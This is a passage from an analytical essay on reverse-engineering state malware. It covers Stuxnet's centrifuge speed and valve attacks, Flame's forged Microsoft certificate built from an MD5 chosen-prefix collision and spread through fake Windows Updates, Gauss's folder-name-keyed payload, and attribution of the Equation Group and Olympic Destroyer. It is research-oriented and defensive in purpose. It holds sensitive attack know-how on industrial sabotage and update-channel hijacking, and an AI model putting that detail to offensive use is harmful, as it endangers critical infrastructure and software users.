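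Symantec and Langner also disagree about how the speed attack fooled the control room. Symantec says that Stuxnet recorded the converters' normal frequencies and played them back, through the false library, to WinCC, the Siemens program that shows operators the state of a plant. Langner calls the claim that the speed attack used a recording the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. In his account, the plant's program had stopped, so the PLC's memory kept the last normal values and WinCC went on displaying them. Both may be right, since Langner is describing code on the PLC and Symantec a library on the Windows machine. A comparison by McDonald and colleagues slightly favours Symantec, because it shows that Stuxnet 0.5, which did not attack motor speeds, left unchanged most of the library functions that Symantec says did the replaying. The question may not have mattered at Natanz,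 because Langner found no WinCC screen in footage of its control rooms.

### Six groups of 164

Sequence C, the code for the S7-417, was bigger and more complex, and Symantec at first published almost nothing about it. Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* explains that the company left the code undocumented because the attackers had disabled it. The Langner Group worked on it anyway and, by its own account, reported on 15 November 2010 that the code feeds prerecorded sensor readings to the PLC's normal program. In December it described the sequence of steps, and in January it described the match with the plant.

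That match is the strongest numerical evidence in the case. The code is written for six groups of 164 devices, or 984 in total, and it divides each group into 15 clusters. The table gives the size of each cluster and the number of devices in it that the attack affects.

| Cluster | Devices | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 |
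| 7 | 12 | 10 |
| 8 | 16 | 13 |
| 9 | 20 | 14 |
| 10 | 24 | 0 |
| 11 | 20 | 14 |
| 12 | 16 | 13 |
| 13 | 12 | 10 |
| 14 | 8 | 8 |
| 15 | 4 | 4 |

The devices total 164, of which 110 are affected. The cluster sizes match the shape of a centrifuge cascade, which is widest at the feed stage, where fresh gas enters, and narrows towards both ends because less gas reaches the later stages. Langner Group's *Applying Aqazadeh's revelations to Stuxnet forensic analysis* (2011) compared the cluster sizes with a cascade layout that an Iranian official had made public and found the same arrangement in reverse order. The order is probably reversed only because the stages were counted from opposite ends, since Langner later numbered the plant's stages from the end where the enriched uranium comes out.

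Langner found further support in Iranian television footage and press photographs. They show centrifuges in four lines of 43, with eight of the 172 places empty. A control-room screen displays one dot for each centrifuge, and the dots show the borders between stages. Fifteen stage sizes in the right order are very hard to explain by anything except an IR-1 cascade. The Langner Group concluded at the end of 2010 that a full analysis required a good understanding of how such a cascade works, but not access to the control cabinets at Natanz.

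Symantec documented sequence C on 11 February 2011, in version 1.4 of its dossier. The blog post *Symantec dossier updated v14* (2011) notes that the company had confirmed the Langner team's finding about false readings and had changed its wording about the target. The dossier suggested that the six groups "could be six cascades containing 164 centrifuges each". It did not credit Langner, and the Langner Group listed four of its results with the dates it had published them, adding "not good style, fellows". Langner clearly published first, but if Symantec worked out the details independently, two teams got the same numbers from the same machine code, which gives everyone else more reason to trust those numbers.

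Symantec and the Langner Group disagreed about whether this code could run. Symantec found that it lacked a function to create data block 8061, which should have held the addresses of the devices and the values to send them. Without that block the attack could not start, and Symantec called sequence C unfinished and wrote that its effect on the devices was "unknown". The Langner Group suggested that the missing block might belong to the plant's own software, in which case it would already have been on the PLC at Natanz. The group thought a few errors were normal in some 12,000 lines of code written under time pressure. It had also seen in the laboratory that the false library kept checking PLCs for a related block, which would make little sense if the attackers had never loaded the code. But it said nobody knew whether the code had run at Natanz.

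### What the older version added

In February 2013 McDonald and colleagues described Stuxnet 0.5, which contained a working version of the missing function. The function creates block 8061 by searching the Step 7 project for the labels that engineers give to each device. In a label such as PV-A21-8-160, PV stands for a type of valve, A21 is the module, 8 is the cascade and 160 is the centrifuge. The function accepts modules A21 to A28 and up to 18 cascades. Public descriptions of Natanz mention modules A24, A26 and A28, each with 18 cascades. The function rates the cascades and selects the best six for attack.

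The devices were valves, and the older sample settled most of the argument about sequence C. Stuxnet created the missing block, contrary to the Langner Group's suggestion, but the later versions could not run the attack, as Langner accepted in 2013. Symantec had wrongly thought the code was unfinished. The attackers had completed it years earlier and then removed part of it. But Symantec had read the numbers correctly, since the affected devices it listed in 2011, without knowing what they were, have the same distribution over the 15 stages as the 110 valve closures in Stuxnet 0.5. An AI system could take a similar test, in which it analyzes the incomplete code and its answers are checked against the older version, although the answers have been online since 2013.

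Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* explains that IR-1 centrifuges break often and that a crash can damage others nearby, so Iran gave each centrifuge three fast valves that cut it off from the shared pipes when a sensor detects dangerous vibration. The S7-417 controls these valves as part of what Langner calls the Cascade Protection System. Closing off too many centrifuges in one stage raises the pressure in the rest, so Iran added an exhaust valve to each stage to let gas out.

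Stuxnet 0.5 used this safety system to raise the pressure in the centrifuges. It first waited for steady operation, with at least one cascade running for more than 35 days or all of them together for more than 297. It then recorded the PLC's sensor inputs for 21 seconds and replayed them in a loop, so the plant's own program kept running on false readings while its commands had no effect. The malware closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each chosen cascade but left the feed stage open, so gas kept flowing in and the pressure rose. It waited until the pressure near the feed stage was five times its normal value, or for about two hours, then opened most of the other valves and started again. Langner assumes, with some uncertainty, that it kept the exhaust valves shut by falsifying the calibration of the pressure sensors.

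The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) estimates a normal pressure of 20 to 30 torr at the rotor wall (the air around us is at about 760). Raising the pressure fivefold would bring it to 100 to 150 torr, and uranium hexafluoride turns solid at about 130 torr at room temperature. A solid layer would unbalance the rotor or overload its wall. Langner puts the threshold for solidifying lower, at about 75 torr. The Institute could not tell whether the code also closed the cascade's outlets. If it did, all 54 centrifuges with open valves might break, but the loss would be at most 30, about 18% of the cascade, if the outlets stayed open or the 24 centrifuges in the feed stage survived.

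The find also moved the probable start of the operation back to 2005, when the attackers set up command servers disguised as those of an advertising agency. The older version spread only through Step 7 projects and used no Windows flaws. The attackers set it to stop spreading on 4 July 2009, twelve days after compiling the first known version with the speed attack.

Langner writes that an analyst in 2007 would have taken the file for an ordinary Step 7 project that lacked a copyright notice. Langner Group's *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013) concludes that nobody would ever have discovered the valve attack without the later, cruder version. If so, outsiders know about the more sophisticated attack only because its makers left parts of it in the cruder one.

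### Why the attackers changed tactics

The speed attack was much easier to notice than the valve attack. It suspended the PLC's normal program for up to 50 minutes at a time, which an experienced engineer would eventually have spotted. Langner thinks the staff could have heard it if they had taken off their ear protection while 164 centrifuges slowed down and sped up. The zero-days and stolen certificates also gave antivirus companies a good reason to examine the file closely.

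Langner suggests, based on these differences, that a small group of control-system specialists lost the project to a larger organisation with "a new center of gravity in Maryland", where the NSA has its headquarters. He thinks the people who took over worried less about discovery and may have seen an advantage in showing the world what a cyberweapon could do. He concedes that nobody knows whether they intended this.

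The change has simpler explanations. McDonald and colleagues think it suggests that the valve attack had not fully achieved its purpose, and the Institute for Science and International Security concludes that the operators wanted to destroy more centrifuges. Langner himself suggests that the attackers may have lost their way of getting files directly onto the right computers and needed a worm that could spread by itself. That would explain the zero-days even if the attackers still cared about being caught. They also still took a lot of trouble to hide, and a team that wanted to be noticed is unlikely to have written the false library or waited 27 days between attacks.

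Langner says his team first assumed that Stuxnet's two attacks ran at the same time, and then that the simple one came first. Stuxnet 0.5 showed that the complex one was older. Other versions are still missing, so researchers may have to revise this order again.

Langner also argues that the attackers deliberately limited the damage. Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running in the summer of 2010 and about 5,000 in reserve. He thinks that destroying every running machine would have delayed Iran by no more than two years, and that a slow rise in breakages would cause a similar delay while also making the engineers doubt their own competence. His evidence is that the speed attack left the Cascade Protection System working, although the attackers already had code to disable it. Albright and colleagues interpreted much the same fact differently in 2010. Symantec had told them that it found nothing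 in Stuxnet to stop the plant from emptying gas out of its centrifuges in an emergency, and they took this as a reason the attack might have done less damage than its makers hoped. The missing code could be restraint or an oversight, and I know of no way to tell which from a sample.

### How many centrifuges broke

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues based it on the IAEA's quarterly inspection reports, which give the state of each module. In June 2009, 12 of the 18 cascades in module A26 were enriching uranium. By November only six were, and by the end of January 2010 Iran had disconnected 11. Those 11 held 1,804 centrifuges, though some of these may not have broken. The Institute concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010.

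The timing fits, because the first known speed attack dates from June 2009 and would have needed some months to reach the plant. The number is also high for ordinary wear. Officials close to the IAEA said up to 10% of the centrifuges could fail in a year. In November 2009 about 36 cascades, or 5,900 centrifuges, were probably spinning, so up to 590 could fail in a normal year. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", though Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said his staff had found the virus before it did any harm.

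But Albright and colleagues thought A26 might have had a bad batch of parts, though that would not explain why the machines took so long to fail. Module A24 showed no obvious damage, perhaps because Iran quickly replaced its broken machines or because the module used other converters. Iran's output of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010. Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet "a reasonable explanation", which seems about right.

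The 984 centrifuges in the code do not confirm the figure of 1,000, even though the numbers are close. The 984 belong to the valve attack, which could not run in the known versions from 2009 and 2010.

The evidence for the valve attack's effects is weaker still. The Institute for Science and International Security notes that up to 20% of the centrifuges crashed when Natanz started up, close to the 18% in its own calculation, but that incompetent operation could also have caused this. It also found that output per centrifuge fell sharply in late 2008 and early 2009, but called its conclusion preliminary.

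Langner became more cautious over time. At the end of 2010, the Langner Group expected that Stuxnet had damaged many more than 984 centrifuges and that the next IAEA inspection would make this clear. Two months later, it said nobody could be sure whether the objects that cameras had recorded leaving the plant were broken centrifuges "or oversize soda cans". By 2013, Langner accepted that the problems in the IAEA's 2009 reports could, in theory, have been unrelated to Stuxnet.

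## Reconstructing secret cryptography: Flame and Gauss

Stuxnet's analysts had the code they were trying to explain. Flame and Gauss, two spying tools that became public in 2012, posed harder problems. Flame's makers had used a secret mathematical method to forge a Microsoft certificate, and outsiders worked out most of the method from the certificate alone. With Gauss, they had the encrypted payload and knew exactly how it was encrypted, but they couldn't decrypt it.

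### Twenty modules and a missing signature

Flame had about 20 modules, and its operators chose which ones each victim received. According to Kaspersky, one infected machine might have seven and another 15. The modules could record sound through the microphone, log keystrokes, list nearby Bluetooth devices, and take screenshots when the victim opened certain programs, such as chat applications.

CrySyS Lab's *sKyWIper (a.k.a. Flame a.k.a. Flamer)* (2012) describes a 6-megabyte main file that started with Windows and created several other files. One of these (0.6 megabytes) probably took the screenshots, and another (0.2 megabytes) probably spread the malware over networks. The lab counted five encryption methods, three kinds of compression and at least five file formats. Some of the encryption was crude, and in one file the attackers had only flipped every bit.

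The lab called Flame "arguably" the most complex malware ever found, but *Why Flame is Lame* (Ullrich, 2012) described it as a number of programs held together by a Lua script. Kaspersky's figures partly support Ullrich. Much of Flame's bulk was ready-made code for jobs like compression and encrypted connections, and Kaspersky thought an average developer could write and debug its 3,000 or so lines of Lua in about a month. But Kaspersky still expected a full analysis to take a year, because even Stuxnet, at half a megabyte, had taken several months.

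CrySyS Lab's and Kaspersky's first reports on Flame both missed its most impressive feature, code signed as if it came from Microsoft. CrySyS Lab found no valid digital signature, and neither lab found a zero-day. But Kaspersky knew that Flame had infected fully patched Windows 7 machines over the network, and it suspected an unknown flaw. Microsoft explained the infections on 3 June 2012, when it announced that attackers had used an old cryptographic algorithm to sign the code.

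### Two documents, one signature

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length number. MD5, which Ron Rivest designed in 1991, produces 128 bits. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, so the hash works as a fingerprint. To sign a document digitally, the signer normally computes its hash and signs that. Anyone who checks the signature computes the hash again and compares it with the signed one.

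The weak point is that the signature also fits any other document with the same hash. Two such documents are called a collision. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes, but a good hash function makes them too hard to find. For MD5, a blind search should take about 2^64 attempts. That is far fewer than the 2^128 possible hashes because any two of the files tried can match, just as 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday.

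MD5 reads a file in blocks of 64 bytes. It keeps a running value of four 32-bit words, and each block changes this value in 64 steps. The value after the last block is the hash. If two files reach the same running value at the same point, and everything after that point is identical, they have the same hash.

In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found a practical way to make collisions, but it was of little use to forgers because both files had to start with the same text and could differ only in some random-looking bytes. In 2007 Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published a chosen-prefix collision, which starts from two different texts that the attacker chooses. Suppose one text is a contract for £10 and the other a contract for £10,000. The attacker computes a short run of junk bytes to add to each so that their running values match. If a customer then signs the first contract,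 the signature is also valid for the second.

### Posing as Windows Update

A certificate is a signed statement of who holds a cryptographic key and what the key may be used for. Microsoft had been moving away from MD5 since at least 2008 but overlooked a service that issued certificates for software licences. Flame's makers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash. They got Microsoft's service to sign the one that looked like a harmless licence certificate. They then copied the signature to the other, which let them sign programs as Microsoft.

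Fillinger and Stevens (2015), in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, give an account of how Flame used it, drawing on work by the security researcher Alex Sotirov:

1. An infected computer told others on its local network that it was their proxy, the machine that passes on their web traffic. Windows had a feature for finding proxies automatically, and Flame abused it.
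2. When another computer looked for Windows updates, the request went through the infected one, which forced the connection to drop its encryption.
3. The infected computer sent back a fake update signed with the forged certificate.
4. Windows traced the signature to Microsoft, accepted it and ran the program, which installed Flame.

On Windows Vista and earlier, the attackers could have used any ordinary licence certificate from the service without a collision. They needed the collision to attack later versions, including the Windows 7 machines that were infected. ICS-CERT (2012), the US government's response team for industrial systems, warned that the problem affected every supported version of Windows.

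### Finding the lost twin

Marc Stevens works at CWI, a mathematics and computer science institute in Amsterdam. When Flame's certificates began to circulate, people asked whether he could confirm that the forgery involved a collision. The obvious way to check is to compare the two colliding files, but only the malicious certificate was available, and the harmless one is still lost.

Stevens had written a program for this situation in 2008. His paper *Counter-cryptanalysis* explains that a collision attack leaves traces in each of the two files. Only a few patterns of difference between two blocks are known to make a collision feasible, so an attacker can't choose the differences freely. In all the published attacks, the internal values of the two computations are also either equal or differ only in the top bit of each word at some step partway through a block.

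The program takes a block from the surviving file and guesses one of the known patterns, which gives a candidate for the twin's block. It then takes the internal value at a step such as 44 and guesses whether the top bits differ. MD5's steps are reversible given the block, so the program can run the twin's computation back to the start of the block and forward to the end. If both files end the block with the same running value, the guesses were right. The program tries 222 combinations for each block, and the chance that a file with no twin produces a match by accident is about 222 in 2^128.

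The program took 0.03 seconds on Flame's certificate. It found four consecutive collision blocks and reconstructed the harmless certificate's version of each. It could not recover the text before them, so the rest of that certificate remains unknown.

The differences between the blocks didn't match any published method, including the one Stevens's team had made public in June 2009, which he had assumed the attackers used. The attackers had used the patterns from Wang's first collision in a new arrangement. In a June 2012 CWI statement, Stevens said that the design "required world-class cryptanalysis".

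### Working backwards to the method

Fillinger and Stevens reconstructed most of the attack from the four pairs of blocks. The attack began with a birthday search, a large-scale search for two endings that bring the certificates' running values close together. After the search, two of the four words in the running values had to differ in a fixed way, and the other two could differ only where the attackers knew how to remove the differences. The four pairs of blocks then removed the differences.

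Fillinger and Stevens found that the blocks worked in pairs, whereas Stevens had first assumed that each block was aimed at one exact set of differences. The first two blocks removed the differences in one word, except for a single known one, and let parts of another word change at random. The last two removed the differences in that other word, including the random ones, along with the one left in the first word. This takes less computation because the first two blocks have fewer conditions to meet.

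The attackers could also shift work between the two stages, because a stricter birthday search leaves less for the blocks to remove. Fillinger and Stevens estimated, partly by simulation, how much computation each stage needs under the possible settings. They proved that no setting brings the total below 2^46.6 MD5 computations, each of which processes one block. The setting that best fits the observed blocks takes 2^49.3. Stevens's preliminary 2013 estimate, a little over 2^44, was too low.

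They estimate that the best fit requires roughly 40,000 processor core-hours, or three days on about 560 cores. This implies that each core performs about 4.8 million MD5 computations a second. The table applies that speed to the other figures, with an assumed rental price of 10 US cents per core-hour.

| Way of making one collision | MD5 computations | Core-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published 2009 method, also with four blocks | 2^44.55 | 1,500 | $150 |
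| Flame's method, lower bound | 2^46.6 | 6,200 | $620 |
| Flame's method, best fit | 2^49.3 | 40,000 | $4,000 |
| Blind search with no shortcut | 2^64.85 | 1.9 billion | $190 million |

One collision was therefore cheap, but the attackers probably needed many. Microsoft's server filled in parts of the certificate itself, such as the serial number, so the attackers had to predict them, and a wrong prediction wasted a collision. No outsider knows how many attempts they made. A hundred attempts at the best fit would have cost $400,000. They also had to finish each collision quickly, so they needed hundreds of cores at once, which Fillinger and Stevens call "large but not unreasonable even for academic research groups". Graphics cards could have done the birthday search for less. The table leaves out the researchers' salaries, which may have been the biggest expense.

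The last row suggests an upper limit on the attackers' computing power. An anonymous reviewer of the paper pointed out that if the attackers had had enough computing power for a blind search, they would not have needed to develop a new method. The search would have taken about 390 years on 560 cores.

### Good enough, or holding back?

Flame's method needed at least four times as much computing as the published one, and 27 times as much at the best fit. Other parts of the attack were also inferior. For one of the blocks, Flame used a differential path (the plan behind the block) that had to satisfy 328 conditions. Stevens used his team's public software to build a replacement with about 276, which took about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor. Fewer conditions make a path easier to use. Fillinger and Stevens concluded in 2015 that the attack required significant expertise but showed "no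 indications at all of superior techniques". This judgment is much less favorable than the one from June 2012, and it deserves more weight because it came after the reconstruction.

The state team behind Flame may have developed its method before a better one was available to download, then kept it because it worked. Stevens guessed that the work began after the first chosen-prefix attack appeared in 2007 but before his own team released its software in 2009. The forged certificate became valid on 19 February 2010, which fits his guess, though an attacker can fake that date.

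Alternatively, the makers may have had something better and kept it out of the malware. The cryptographer Matt Blaze, quoted by Network Computing, thought the unpublished mathematics pointed to a large state, but he also thought intelligence agencies would be very reluctant to expose a new technique in malware. Fillinger and Stevens doubt that the makers held back. Nobody had publicly described how to detect a collision from a single file, so the makers had no obvious reason to fear exposure, and if they had feared it, they could have used the public software. I find this persuasive but not conclusive, since an agency might protect its best methods out of habit.

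In either case, the certificate shows at least that somebody on the team could devise a working variant of an attack that very few people in the world understood at the time. The large amount of computation shows that the team had hardware to spare, but it isn't evidence of greater skill, since a more skilled team would have needed less.

Even after researchers worked out the mathematics, some details of the attack remained unknown. One is how the attackers used tunnels, a known trick that lets an attacker change certain bits of a block without disturbing the first 24 steps, so that one partial solution yields many more. A tunnel's strength is the number of bits available for this. In Flame's four blocks the strengths were 7, 13, 10 and 9, an average of 9.75, when 17 or 18 was possible. Stevens had suggested that the attackers used tunnels where they happened to find them, but that would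 give an average of about 7. If they instead deliberately fixed some bits to make tunnels more common, the average would be about 9.7. This explanation fits much better, but as Fillinger (2013) admits in *Reconstructing the Cryptanalytic Attack behind the Flame Malware*, nobody can test it conclusively with only one output of the attack. For the same reason, researchers can't tell how the attackers built their differential paths.

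### A payload that only one machine can open

Kaspersky found Gauss because it resembled Flame. Kaspersky (2012) recorded more than 2,500 infections from late May of that year. Most victims were in Lebanon. The malware targeted customers of several Lebanese banks, as well as Citibank and PayPal, according to SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky Looks for Help Deciphering Gauss Malware*. It also installed a font called Palida Narrow, for reasons nobody could explain. Cryptography Engineering's *On Gauss* (2012) described Gauss as fairly ordinary government malware apart from the font and an encrypted payload that it carried on USB sticks.

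Malware often contains encrypted parts, but it usually contains the key as well, because it has to decrypt them on the victim's machine. Analysts can find the key in the code or run the malware and watch it decrypt itself. Gauss instead computes the key from the names of folders on the infected computer, and only the intended target has the right ones. GrayFish, the Equation Group's implant, protects its next stage in a similar way.

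Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* sets out the procedure:

1. Gauss lists the folders in the computer's Path, a Windows setting that tells the system where to look for programs.
2. It adds the names of folders in Program Files, but only those that start with a character that comes after "z" in the Unicode table. This could be a symbol such as "~" or a letter in a script such as Arabic or Hebrew.
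3. It forms every possible pair of entries from the list and adds 16 fixed bytes, called a salt, to each pair.
4. It computes the MD5 hash of the result, then the hash of that hash, and so on 10,000 times.
5. It compares the final value with one stored in the malware. If no pair matches, it stops.
6. If a pair matches, it repeats the hashing with a second salt, and the new result gives the key that decrypts the payload.

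An analyst with the sample has both salts, the stored value and all the instructions, but not the folder names, and can't reverse the hashing to recover them. Flame's technique doesn't help, because it produces two new inputs with the same hash, and the analyst needs the one input that Gauss's makers used. Even if a different pair happened to pass the check in step 5, the second salt means it would almost certainly produce the wrong key in step 6.

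The remaining option is to guess. Kaspersky tried millions of combinations of known names without success. In August 2012 it published the salts, the stored values and the first bytes of the encrypted sections from four samples, and asked anyone interested in cryptology or mathematics to help.

### Fourteen years of guessing

Cryptography Engineering said the job needed fast graphics cards more than cryptographers. A rough calculation supports this. Each guess takes about 10,000 MD5 computations, so at the speed in Fillinger and Stevens's estimate, one core can test about 480 pairs a second. A million possible Path entries and a million folder names make a trillion pairs, which would take about 580,000 core-hours to test, or $58,000 at 10 cents per core-hour. Graphics cards would make it much cheaper. The search is therefore affordable, but it works only if the right names are on the lists,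 and they may not be if the target runs a program written for one organisation.

The password-cracking expert Jens Steube wrote oclGaussCrack, a program that uses graphics cards to test guesses against the stored value, and released it as open source at the end of 2012. The payload was still unsolved then, according to Kaspersky's *Hashcat's GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (2012). In April 2020, a user called abc882 asked on the forum for Steube's password-cracking software whether everyone had given up or someone had succeeded and chosen to keep quiet. By December 2026, nobody had publicly reported decrypting the payload. A government may have decrypted it in secret, and the owner of the target machine could decrypt it immediately by running the malware.

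Gauss would be an unusual test for an AI system. A model can't recall the key from its training data if nobody has published it, and a correct key would be easy to recognise because the decrypted data has to contain a particular number. But we would learn little about a model's ability if it failed, since the key depends on the name of a folder the model has no way to see.

Gauss's encryption was simple. It combined MD5 and RC4, two old and well-known algorithms, with functions that come with Windows. Quarkslab's *Bradley hash and decrypt Gauss* compares it with Bradley, an earlier design for this kind of malware, which has several encrypted layers and checks whether it is being watched. Gauss appears to decrypt all its sections together, so one correct guess would probably decrypt them all. A competent programmer could have built this without any of the mathematics behind Flame's certificate.

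The makers of Gauss had to know two folder names on the target's computer before they could encrypt the payload. Gauss may have helped them get this kind of detail, because its USB module saved a file on the stick with a lot of information about each computer it reached.

Kaspersky noted that Gauss's encrypted part is big enough to hold a Stuxnet-like attack on industrial equipment, but it could also hold many other things. In Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* (2012), Kaspersky's Roel Schouwenberg warned that even the decrypted code might not identify the target system. For now, researchers have to judge the skill of Gauss's makers mainly from the unencrypted parts, which steal passwords and banking data.

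## Linking tools to one another and to a state: the Equation Group

Most attribution starts from a resemblance between pieces of malware, such as Flame and Gauss. Analysts group the samples that seem to have the same makers, then ask which state the makers work for. They use seven main kinds of evidence, and an attacker who knows about them can fake any of them.

| Evidence | How strong it is | How it can mislead |
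|---|---|---|
| Code overlap | Strong sign of a common source if the code is long and was never public | Programmers copy from open-source tools and from other people's malware |
| Rare cryptographic constants | Useful for finding related samples, weaker as proof | Anyone can copy a number, and a compiler can produce an unusual one |
| Reused exploits | Moderate sign of contact between two groups while the flaw is secret | Two groups can find the same flaw, or one can capture the other's exploit |
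| Build times | Weak for one file, moderate for dozens | A programmer can change them in seconds |
| Leftover names | Strong if they match a list that was secret when the malware was built | A programmer can plant any word |
| Shared servers | Strong sign of the same operators if the dates match | Domain names change owners, and attackers can break into each other's servers |
| Choice of victims | Weak alone | Several states may want the same information, and attackers can add decoys |

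Several kinds of evidence are much harder to forge than a single clue, because the forger has to make them all agree. Kaspersky's 2015 work on the Equation Group used all seven kinds.

### Six families of malware

Kaspersky divided the group's tools into six families. EquationLaser was in use from about 2001. EquationDrug replaced it in 2003, and GrayFish later replaced EquationDrug. DoubleFantasy and its probable successor, TripleFantasy, checked new victims, and Fanny was a worm. The group may be older than its known tools. Kaspersky found that some of its command servers had domain names that seemed to date from 1996, though the group may not have been the first to own those names.

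An attack usually began with DoubleFantasy, a small implant that reported what kind of computer it was on. If the operators were interested, they installed EquationDrug or GrayFish; otherwise, they could make DoubleFantasy delete itself. They were also selective about whom they infected. On some jihadist discussion forums, a hidden script attacked only visitors who had logged in, skipped certain internet addresses in Jordan, Turkey and Egypt, and sent the visitor's user name to a server that could allow or block the attack.

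EquationDrug was a platform for plugins, each with its own number. Kaspersky had found 30 of these numbers, all even, the highest being 80CA in hexadecimal, and concluded that 86 plugins were still undiscovered. If the numbering starts at 8000, however, there are only 102 even numbers up to 80CA, which would leave 72 plugins undiscovered. Both figures are rough guesses, because the developers may have skipped some numbers.

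Some of the malware families shared a library of exploits known as PrivLib, and a signature that Kaspersky wrote for this library in 2014 flagged Fanny. Kaspersky's server lists show one domain name under both EquationLaser and EquationDrug, and two others under both EquationDrug and GrayFish. Sharing servers and unpublished code is good evidence that the same organisation ran these tools.

The cryptographic evidence is weaker than it looks. The encryption algorithms RC5 and RC6 prepare their keys by repeatedly adding the hexadecimal number 9E3779B9. The Equation Group's code subtracts 61C88647 instead. The two numbers add up to 2^32, so both operations give the same result in 32-bit arithmetic, which discards multiples of 2^32. Kaspersky searched the web for 61C88647 together with another constant from the same algorithms and got barely two pages of results, compared with 2,500 hits for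 the usual form. But web searches mostly find source code, and a compiler can turn the addition into the subtraction, so the rare number may come from the compiler rather than the programmer.

Regin has the same unusual constant, but Kaspersky still concluded that a different group had made it. The company noted that Regin used a different processor instruction to store one of the numbers, and that one victim had both Regin and EquationDrug. Neither point is conclusive, because compiler settings can change an instruction and one government could have two teams that infect the same machine.

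### Rewriting a hard drive

A hard drive has its own processor, which runs a program called firmware. Manufacturers provide commands for updating it. Kaspersky recovered two versions of a module that used such commands to install the Equation Group's own firmware. The 2010 version covered six categories of drive, and the 2013 version covered 12. Code in the firmware survives formatting the disk and reinstalling Windows, and the module could also keep data in a hidden area of the disk. Kaspersky found only a few victims of the module, and thought almost no other group in the world was capable of the technique.

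Victims can't easily check for it. Costin Raiu of Kaspersky explained in a comment on the company's announcement that there is a standard way to write a drive's firmware but none to read it back.

The Chinese security company Antiy began checking these findings two days after Kaspersky published them. *A Trojan That Can Modify the Hard Disk Firmware* (Antiy Labs, 2015) describes how the module installs a driver that communicates with the disk's controller. Antiy watched the module send a command that asks a drive to identify itself, but had not decoded many of the other commands. It admitted that progress was "extremely slow" because its team knew too little about disk firmware. Antiy's work independently confirms part of the mechanism, but its account of how the firmware is rewritten relies more on general knowledge of how drives update themselves.

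Antiy also found two version numbers and four server names for DoubleFantasy that Kaspersky hadn't listed. Kaspersky had reported that the implant looked for 10 security products, and Antiy counted 13, including one from 360, a company whose customers are mainly in China. Antiy took this as further evidence that China was a target.

Antiy and Kaspersky judged the difficulty differently. Antiy argued that a patient attacker could have worked out the firmware commands without stealing technical documents from the manufacturers. Schneier, in *The Equation Group's Sophisticated Hacking and Exploitation Tools*, expected criminals to have versions of such techniques within three to five years. These views are compatible with Kaspersky's, because a technique within reach of a patient team can still be rare, but they make the module less useful for identifying a particular state.

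### Fanny and Stuxnet

Fanny used two Windows flaws that also appear in Stuxnet, the shortcut-file flaw and one that gave Fanny full control of the computer. Both were unknown to Microsoft when Fanny first used them. According to Kaspersky's *A Fanny Equation*, Stuxnet's makers added one exploit in June 2009 and the other in March 2010, 11 and 20 months after Fanny's apparent build date.

Two teams might independently find one such flaw, but finding the same two is harder to explain as coincidence. The code for taking control differed, as Fanny's worked on several versions of Windows and Stuxnet's on only one. But both programs had functions that returned distinctive, unused numbers, perhaps left over from debugging, which suggests that the programmers followed similar rules. Kaspersky also found Equation Group malware on some of the first machines that Stuxnet infected. It concluded that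 the two groups were "either the same or working closely together", which fits the evidence well.

Kaspersky also claimed that the Equation Group had these exploits before Stuxnet's makers did. That is harder to support, because the dates only show when each group used them. The early version of Stuxnet that McDonald and colleagues described needed no Windows flaws, so its makers could have had both exploits for years without using them.

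### From a group to a country

Kaspersky's reports do not name the agency that ran the Equation Group, but they contain considerable evidence that points to the United States, including code names that the developers forgot to remove. GROK, the name of a keylogger, also appears in documents that *Der Spiegel* had published about the NSA. BACKSNARF matches the name of a project on a leaked list from Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit. Help Net Security's *Analysis of Equation Group's espionage platform discovers another link to the NSA* quotes the journalist Dan Goodin, who thought it extremely unlikely that two unrelated state projects would share that name. GROK's apparent build date is August 2011, well before the leaks, which makes it less likely that a forger copied the names from them.

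The build times suggest that the developers worked a regular working week. Kaspersky listed 80 days between 2001 and 2013 on which they compiled parts of EquationDrug. Only three fall on a weekend, compared with about 23 if the days were random, though one of the 80 is a public holiday, New Year's Day 2008. A forger would have had to keep up this pattern across many files.

The hours are less informative. They fit a time zone three or four hours behind UTC (the international reference time) if the developers started work at 8 or 9 in the morning. The US east coast is four hours behind UTC in summer and five in winter, so developers there would have had to start at about 7 in winter. Four strings left in the malware are better evidence because they include local times. All four date from July to October 2008 and are exactly four hours behind UTC, which matches the US east coast in those months,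 but also parts of Canada, the Caribbean and South America.

Kaspersky found victims in more than 30 countries, with the most in Iran and Russia. The victims included governments, nuclear researchers, telecoms companies and Islamic scholars. These targets would fit the interests of American intelligence, but other countries spy on many of the same people.

Schneier called the group "almost certainly the NSA". He also quoted a Reuters report in which a former NSA employee said Kaspersky's analysis was correct. The Shadow Brokers later leaked tools that provided a much better test.

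### A forged fingerprint

In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Games' website went down, so people couldn't print their tickets, and Wi-Fi failed for reporters at the opening ceremony. Security companies soon found similarities to the work of several known groups.

Talos, the security research team of the American company Cisco, explained how each of these clues could mislead. The malware wiped large files by overwriting only the first 4,096 bytes, as did a tool from Lazarus, a group that many researchers connect with North Korea. But anyone could have copied this method from published analyses. The company Intezer had found that 18.5% of the code matched a tool used by the Chinese group APT3, but that tool was based on Mimikatz, an open-source program for stealing passwords. Intezer also found a function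 for generating encryption keys that it had previously seen only in malware from another Chinese group, APT10. This was harder to dismiss, but it conflicted with the evidence for Lazarus. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) suggested that so many unrelated overlaps in one program might themselves be a sign of deception.

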